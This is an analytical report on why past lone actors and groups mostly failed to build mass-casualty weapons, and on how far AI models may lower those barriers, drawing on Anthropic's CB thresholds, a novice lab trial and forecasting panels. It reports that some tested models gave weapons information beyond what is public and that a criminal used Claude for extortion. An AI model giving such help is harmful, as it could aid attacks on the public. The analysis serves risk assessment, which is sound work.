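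Violent groups have still managed some difficult engineering. *Designing Danger* (2016), a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Security* edited by Gary Ackerman, collects case studies. They include Hamas's tunnels into Israel, the submarines the Colombian guerrilla movement FARC developed for smuggling drugs, the private radio network of the Mexican cartel Los Zetas, A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, and Aum's nuclear and chemical work. Ackerman (2016) compared the cases and concluded that at least some groups were capable of "genuinely impressive feats of engineering" even while security forces hunted them, though success was never guaranteed.

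Groups seem most likely to attempt such a project when circumstances change, their existing methods stop working and they cannot get the new technology from anyone else. Rivinius (2016), summarising the issue for the research consortium START, lists five traits that may go with success:

- a taste for risk
- willingness to spend heavily over a long period
- a specialised team in a fairly safe place
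- persistence after setbacks
- expertise, or an easy way of getting it

Ackerman offers these as hypotheses. The editors chose only a few cases, so readers can't tell from the list how often groups with all five traits fail. Aum had most of these traits and succeeded only partly with chemical weapons. People building a tunnel or a boat can see at once what is wrong with it, which may matter. Forest points out that a group may be unable to test a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon before using it, which leaves it without that feedback.

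None of the cases concerns a lone actor, but the traits help to explain the third column of the table. One person can be reckless and persistent, and a few have real expertise. Money and a safe place to work are harder to get. If Ivins was guilty, he got both from the US Army. Hackers need little money and can work safely at home, because a failed program doesn't injure anyone or give off a smell that could expose them. A lone actor also avoids the coordination problems that defeated several state programmes, but must have every skill the project needs.

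### Motive

In the 1970s the RAND analyst Brian Jenkins argued that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching and not a lot of people dead. Hijackers and hostage-takers then were bargaining for prisoners, money or recognition, and a massacre would have lost them sympathy. Jenkins's view was a good answer to Taylor, because even if a group could have built a nuclear bomb, it had little use for one.

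Later attacks contradicted this view. Aum tried to kill crowds, the Oklahoma City bombers killed 168 people in 1995, and al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 in September 2001. Jenkins himself later wrote that many terrorists now wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. The older view still has some value, because most groups have a cause to promote and supporters to keep, and Forest thinks the fear of looking like deranged mass murderers still restrains them.

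Attackers who do want mass death have another reason to avoid exotic weapons. Forest argues that groups are somewhat afraid of failure and that more complicated plots are less likely to work. In the roundtable, Egert similarly asks why anyone would spend years on a crude biological weapon that may not work when explosives will produce deaths, and a video, on a chosen day. The cases support this argument. Even the Islamic State, which had both chemicals and drones, killed more people with car bombs.

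This explains why attempts are rare, but not why determined people such as Aum's leaders failed. The fear of losing supporters also cannot restrain lone actors, who have none. Yet Forest's list of a dozen examples includes at most two lone actors, the sender of the anthrax letters and James Cummings, an American extremist whose plan for a radioactive "dirty bomb" came to light in 2008. The list is only illustrative, but it suggests that very few individuals try.

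The motive to pursue a weapon also depends on how difficult people think it is to make. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his organisation noticed biological weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. If that is true, American warnings about these weapons helped to start al-Qaeda's programme. Public information could also discourage attempts, because an attacker who knows about past failures may choose a gun instead.

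### Prevention

The case for crediting police and regulators is strongest where someone was trying to acquire or use a dangerous technology and an official action hindered them. The removal of enriched uranium from Ukraine in 2012, the raids on chlorine bombers in Iraq and the loss of al-Qaeda's Afghan laboratory all fit this description to some degree. The long absence of nuclear terrorism doesn't by itself show that official action prevented it, because nobody knows how many people would have tried.

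Policing can't be the whole explanation, because Aum and the Islamic State both met little police interference and still struggled. Forest notes that Aum had the protections of a religion and hid behind a chemical business. In 2012 he also made one of the few reassuring forecasts that failed, writing that the world was unlikely ever to see Aum's combination of extremism and technical ability again. Within about three years, the Islamic State was making mustard gas.

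Policing probably works best when an attack takes a long time to prepare. If a secret project has a 3 percent chance of being discovered each month, one that takes three years has about a 33 percent chance of going undetected (0.97³⁶), and one that takes six months has about an 83 percent chance (0.97⁶). If a lack of tacit knowledge slows people down, as Dennis argues, it gives the police more time. Better tools could then make an attack more likely just by shortening the work, even if the police were as good as before.

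Prevention may have worked poorly against computer crime partly because a hacker can attack within days, from another country, using tools that are legal to own in many places. The police caught Calce, de Guzman, Kaye and Mirai's creators only after the damage was done.

### Five stages and their arithmetic

Forecasters often noticed that one step had become easier and inferred that the whole attack had. That inference can be wrong when an attacker must pass several stages. If there are five stages, and the chance of passing each is 0.2 regardless of what happened at the others, the chance of success is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or one in 3,125.

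| Change | Chance of success | About one in | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.00032 | 3,125 | 1 |
| One stage raised to 0.9 | 0.00144 | 694 | 4.5 |
| All five stages raised to 0.5 | 0.03125 | 32 | 98 |

Nearly removing one barrier helps a lone actor much less than moderately lowering all of them. Carlson's curves tracked only one barrier, the price of DNA. Even if that price fell dramatically, an untrained person would still have four others to overcome.

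How much a new technology helps an attacker depends on what the attacker can already do. In an invented example, an attack has five stages, and consumer drones raise the chance of passing one of them, getting a reliable aircraft, from 0.1 to 0.9. An insurgent group that already had explosives, pilots and somewhere to practise might have a 0.9 chance at each of the other four, so its chance of success would rise from about 7 percent to 59 percent. For an individual with a 0.2 chance at each of the others, it would rise from about one in 6,000 to one in 700. Both chances are nine times higher, but only the group's is high enough to make the drone a usable weapon. This matches what happened, as drones transformed insurgencies and did little for lone attackers.

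However, multiplying the probabilities of the stages assumes that they are independent, and this can badly understate the danger because someone who is good at one stage is likely to be good at the next. Suppose that one attacker in ten is an expert who passes each stage with probability 0.8, and that the other nine pass each stage with probability 0.133. The average at every stage is still 0.2. But the chance that a randomly chosen attacker passes all five is now about 0.033, roughly 100 times the figure for independent stages, and experts account for nearly all the successes. This model would produce a record of many ineffective amateurs and one deadly specialist, which resembles the record for biological attacks.

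Attackers can also try again. With three independent attempts at each stage, the chance of passing a stage rises from 0.2 to 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49, and the chance of passing all five rises to about 0.028, 86 times the original figure. Money, a safe site and persistence make repeated attempts possible, which is why Ackerman's traits matter. A lone actor usually can't recover from as many failures, and each one adds to the risk of an accident or a police visit.

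Other links between stages help the defenders. An arrest ends work on every stage, and secrecy makes every stage harder by cutting the attacker off from advice. Nobody has enough data to estimate how strong these links are, so any single figure for an individual's chance of completing such a project is mostly guesswork.

### Explanations the cases cannot separate

Because the groups in the nuclear cases lacked nuclear material, we can't tell what would have happened if they had obtained it, including whether a lack of skill would have stopped them. Skill did affect how quickly state programmes progressed, but those programmes were trying to build reliable weapons for an army.

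In the biological cases, it is hard to separate the effects of skill and management. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) treats the two together, because people pass on tacit knowledge only when an organisation lets them work closely and admit mistakes. That makes sense for a state programme, but the distinction matters for a lone actor, who would escape Aum's bad management but probably share its inexperience with bacteria. The evidence from Aum is consistent with either problem as the cause of its failure.

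If Ivins sent the anthrax letters, all his advantages came from the same job, and we can't tell from a single case which of them he needed.

It is hard to tell whether cyberattacks have caused no mass deaths because attackers lacked a motive or because they knew too little about industrial plants. Even the states that might have been able to cause such deaths had reasons to hold back. Wherever nothing happened, as at the American nuclear plants of the 1970s, it is just as hard to tell whether prevention worked or no one was interested in attacking.

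To separate the explanations, we would need cases in which one factor changed while the others stayed much the same. Consumer drones are the closest example. Armed groups had wanted aircraft for years and already had explosives, and their attacks multiplied after a usable product went on sale. The war in Ukraine makes only the later part of that record harder to interpret. The cases are therefore better evidence that a finished product can replace skill than of which barrier would stop an individual who still has to make the weapon.

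## What the record says about claims of AI misuse

Some of the companies that sell AI now warn that it might give individuals the skill that earlier attackers lacked. Bergen cites a public warning from June 2026 by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, that certain models could already beat virologists with doctorates at answering difficult questions about laboratory work. Amodei had gone further in January, when he feared that a model could make a disturbed loner as capable as such a virologist. Altman and Hassabis were describing how well AI answers questions, while Amodei was describing what a person could do with the answers. Most of the argument about AI misuse is over how far a model's skill at answering questions would make its users more capable.

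### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has published an unusually exact version of the claim. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling the most serious risks from its models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. As Anthropic defined them in September 2026, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it to do the whole job of developing a new type of weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists, whose scarcity is now the main barrier.

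Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November it decided that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets the same model under the name Fable, with strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

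When Anthropic "treats" a model as having reached CB-1, it is taking a precaution. It wrote that nobody could say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passed the threshold. The *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that Anthropic likewise could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, and released it with stricter safeguards. Writers who say Anthropic has proved that its models can help amateurs build weapons are misreading a cautious judgment, much as some misread the Lugar survey.

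CB-1 is the threshold that matters for lone actors. It is a claim about access for people with some technical education, with no date or probability attached. CB-2 concerns a well-funded team, more like Aum Shinrikyo than one person, so a model staying below CB-2 should not reassure anyone about individuals.

Anthropic has also found CB-2 harder to judge as its models have improved. In June 2026 it called its decision about Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear" than earlier ones, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The wording of the threshold had recently changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' policies, says the older version covered help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the change a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists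 it as an "updated threshold". A model can help a team without replacing a world-leading specialist, so the new wording is probably harder to meet.

Outsiders have mostly agreed with Anthropic's verdicts while criticising how it reached them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but complained that nobody knew what test result would have put it above. He doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* assessed the public evidence on the earlier model and reached the same verdict. It noted that the decision may have rested on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom judged chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check.

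### A base rate from fifty quiet years

None of these judgments gives the probability of an attack. Estimates of that probability usually start with the base rate. In the 50 years to 2026, no lone actor is known to have killed a thousand people with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, a cyberattack or a drone. Such an attack may still be possible, so zero would be a poor estimate of next year's probability. Statisticians have standard methods for estimating a probability from a record with no events.

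Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession adds two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without. With no attacks in 50 years, the estimate is (0 + 1)/(50 + 2), or about 1.9 percent a year. A method named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys adds half a year of each kind, which gives (0 + 0.5)/(50 + 1), or about 1 percent a year.

The *rule of three* instead estimates how high the yearly probability could be without making the record very surprising. Dividing three by the number of years without an attack gives 3/50, or 6 percent. At that rate, the chance of 50 years without an attack would be 0.94⁵⁰, or just under 5 percent, and at any higher rate it would be lower.

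| Method | Yearly probability | At least one attack in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys's prior | 1.0% | 9% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.9% | 18% |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 6% | 46% |

The imaginary years represent what a person believed before looking at the record. Laplace's rule treats every yearly probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible at the start, while Jeffreys's method gives more weight to probabilities near 0 or 100 percent. Both use the same 50 years without an event, so their estimates of 2 and 1 percent differ only because of these starting assumptions. Both also ignore everything except the number of years without an event, so Laplace's rule would give the same 1.9 percent for anything that had not happened in 50 years, however implausible.

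The count is debatable. If one employee caused the Bhopal gas leak on purpose, the record contains one attack and Laplace's estimate doubles to 3.8 percent.

A bigger problem is that all three calculations assume the probability is the same every year, past and future, which people who warn about AI deny. The history of drones supports their view. In 2012, after 50 years without a recorded drone attack by a non-state group, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of one in 2013 at 1.9 percent. Hezbollah carried one out that year, and hundreds of groups followed. But forecasters have often believed that a new technology made the past irrelevant, and Taylor was wrong to believe it about nuclear power.

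Waiting to see whether attacks occur would take far too long to show whether AI has raised the risk. If AI had raised the yearly probability of an attack from 1 to 5 percent when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the chance of four years without one would still have been 81 percent, compared with 96 percent if AI had changed nothing. It would take more than 70 years without an attack to favour 1 percent over 5 percent by 20 to one. Researchers can learn much faster by testing whether AI lowers the barriers to an attack.

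### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public test of this kind in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that modelled part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 used the internet without AI. The models ran without safety filters, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

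Four of the 77 AI users (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6 percent). The gap is far too small to be meaningful, so the main result provides no evidence that AI made a large difference to novices.

The secondary results look a little better for AI. AI users had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. The largest difference was on the core task that novices found easiest, where 69 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap grew to 80 percent versus 63 percent and became significant. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of AI users completed 21 of them.

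Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means that AI made success less likely. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it can't rule out a useful amount of help.

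The participants' experience fits the argument about tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a movement or the look of a healthy sample better than text can. On one task the models often gave wrong technical details, and a novice may not know enough to notice. People who used AI more did not do better on the task where the researchers could check this. But more than half of the internet-only group learned a skill that the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor, a result that sceptics of deskilling need to explain.

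The trial left out most of the work at which Aum Shinrikyo failed. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial therefore tested skill, but not access to materials or most of integration. But participants could work only during sessions and had no contact with anyone who knew more, whereas a real attacker could spend years on a project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because the models have improved since.

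### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 77 people to guess the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median guesses with the actual results.

| Group | Would succeed without AI | Would succeed with AI |
|---|---|---|
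| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nearly everyone was too optimistic about the novices and about AI. The virologists did worst, perhaps because their own skill misled them, as Taylor's may have done. The groups were small, though, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

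Much of the alarm about AI and biology rests on expert estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments.

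Most of the experts did not expect AI to pass that test until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a top team by April 2025, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The experts had underestimated how fast AI would learn to answer virologists' questions, and a few months later another panel overestimated how much the answers would help novices. These separate mistakes push the estimate of danger in opposite directions.

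Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast implied a risk of 1.5 percent once o3 passed the test. The second panel gave its estimates after o3 had passed, but still put the risk at 0.3 percent for 2028. Members who took a follow-up survey lowered it to 0.2 percent after seeing the trial's results. The two panels had different members and slightly different definitions of the disaster, which may explain part of the gap. People may also give a higher estimate when asked to imagine one alarming change than after it happens.

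Both panels expected better models to matter. The second panel raised its median estimate to 0.7 percent if a future trial found that 25 percent of AI users completed the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of people without AI. It expected only 7 percent of AI users to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat.

The first panel also thought that safeguards could undo most of the added risk. The experts put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Defenders could therefore stop an attacker at the AI model or at the DNA seller, and the sellers' checks don't depend on AI companies.

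The panels' figures include laboratory accidents and attacks by organisations, while *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the research organisation GovAI, deals with lone attackers. It estimates that AI might raise the yearly probability of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The 1 percent matches the figure from Jeffreys's prior only by coincidence, because that figure was for killing a thousand people with any of five technologies. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, with high uncertainty.

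Nobody will be able to score these forecasts for a long time, because a year without an epidemic would be almost as likely under a forecast of 1.5 percent as under one of 0.2 percent.

### Newer models, tested on paper

Later evidence on stronger models comes mostly from developers, whose experts and volunteers write plans but do no laboratory work. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. None of the specialists rated it as equal to a world-leading expert.

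In a defensive exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with AI specialists and gave them 16 hours to plan protection against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the five teams included an expert on plant diseases. Independent graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the others, and the best team without an expert beat one of the teams that had one on every measure. AI had apparently closed most of the gap between a generalist and a specialist. But everyone in the comparison had a doctorate in biology, and the exercise did not test whether they could carry out their plans.

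The tests of Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, showed a similar pattern. In one planning exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said so. Graders thought that matching the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

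Participants' opinions are weak evidence of whether AI helps. During the 2025 laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced. Finding out whether it helps requires a comparison group, but no one in the published exercises with Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 was randomly assigned to work without the model.

Anthropic's testers also found that Mythos 5.1's assessments of its own plans were too optimistic until a user challenged them. Users who knew enough to do so caught more of the errors, while others carried them into their work. If this holds in laboratories, AI will help a trained scientist more than a beginner, and the most dangerous user will be somebody like Bruce Ivins. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that in September the company blocked scientists who were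 using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

### Continuity or a break

People who expect AI to change little can cite many forecasters who mistook information for capability, from Joy to the intelligence analysts whom Vogel criticised. In their view, a chatbot is a better source of information, which Aum did not lack.

In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) make the fullest case for continuity. They ask what a tool lets its user do, separating practical uses from mental or informational ones. They conclude that AI makes some terrorist work faster, easier and larger in scale, but find limited evidence that it significantly improves what terrorists can do in an attack. They also observe that terrorists tend to choose accessible, reliable technology, which agrees with Cronin's theory and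 most of the cases since 1974. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian reach a similar view in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expecting the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

Bergen accepts nearly all of this history but still thinks AI may end the pattern. His September 2026 article reviews Aum, al-Qaeda in Iraq, the Islamic State and the ricin plots, and attributes their poor results to very high barriers. If he is right about the cause, the record is of little use for predicting what would happen if the barriers were lower. He also notes that terrorists are often well educated. He and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university, as had all the masterminds. Many such people would fit the "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's lower threshold, although these 79 belonged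 to groups.

Bergen's examples of what AI can now do are weaker than his argument. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by AI. The viruses were harmless to people, and the scientists were specialists with a laboratory. Four years earlier, a drug-discovery model had listed thousands of potentially toxic compounds within hours, but Cronin pointed out at the time that listing compounds is far from having one that somebody can make and that works. Bergen concedes both points and says that creating new viruses is still highly complex and needs special laboratories.

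Amodei's comparison with technical support gives a stronger reason to expect AI to break from the past pattern. The Livermore physicists had a good library, but they couldn't look up why their own calculation had gone wrong. An AI model can answer follow-up questions, look at a photograph of a failed experiment and help plan the next step. It could supply some tacit knowledge and some help with integration at once, and moderate gains multiply when they occur at every stage of a project, whereas cheap DNA and better drones each eased mainly one stage.

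The 2025 trial is the best available test of that argument, and it found modest gains at most. Participants who used AI got further through the steps but did not finish more often. A slightly better chance of success at each stage would produce roughly that result in a small sample. A larger trial with current models could show whether the gains have grown enough to matter. Automation would be a more serious change than coaching, since drones spread to armed groups after manufacturers built the skill needed to fly them into the product. An AI that ran laboratory equipment by itself might do the same for biology, but the 2025 trial did not test such a system.

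AI does much less to help people obtain materials. It might help somebody look for a pathogen or a controlled chemical, but it cannot supply one, which is why the experts in the 2025 survey valued checks on DNA orders. AI barely lowers the barrier to nuclear weapons, because advice cannot produce enriched uranium.

Bergen also finds the warnings more credible because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. These leaders know their products, and they lose customers by restricting biology questions. But warning that a product is powerful also advertises it. Insiders such as Taylor, who knew nuclear weapons as well as anyone, are usually right about what a technology does but less reliable about what strangers will do with it.

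Safeguards differ between companies, which makes any single developer's assurances less useful. Bergen cites research by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. It found that 15 provided information beyond what was publicly available and that a third gave "real assistance". The researchers judged written answers, so we can't tell from these results whether anybody could have acted on those answers.

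### How Boko Haram uses AI

Two months after *CTC Sentinel* published *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, a field study challenged its account of what terrorists do with AI. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, some several times. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she found that both main factions used AI for help with weapons, tactical planning, security and post-mission reviews. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that members used leading commercial systems to solve problems. Most earlier research had described terrorists using AI for propaganda and recruitment.

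Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one former fighter's explanation: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Explosives makers have always learned partly from accidents. If AI reduces how many failures a person has to survive, it weakens a barrier that has protected the public from amateurs. But the fighter may have been wrong about the accuracy, and the trial in Massachusetts found many confident mistakes.

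The study is good evidence that terrorists adopt AI quickly once it is cheap and useful, as Glazzard and colleagues would expect of any accessible tool. It is weaker evidence that AI made the attacks deadlier, because it relies on the memories of former members and has no comparison group of fighters who did not use AI. None of the former members described work on weapons of mass destruction. Boko Haram is also a large organisation with its own territory and weapons. Its fighters learned to use AI partly from Islamic State members who came to teach them in person, and a lone actor would not have had that help.

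So far, publicly known cases of AI misuse have followed the older pattern, in which individuals succeed most where they can do the whole job on a computer, and organisations get the most from tools that need weapons, money or practice. For example, a criminal working alone used Claude to extort 17 organisations, which did not require a laboratory.

### Questions to ask about a new claim

- Who would gain the ability: a beginner, a trained scientist, an insider or a funded team?
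- Does the claim say that this person could get a weapon, would use it, or would kill many people with it?
- What event, by what date, would prove it wrong?
- Did the evidence come from exam questions, plans on paper or work in a laboratory?
- How well did similar people do without AI?
- Which barriers did the test remove before it began?
- Which model did the researchers test, and were its safeguards on?
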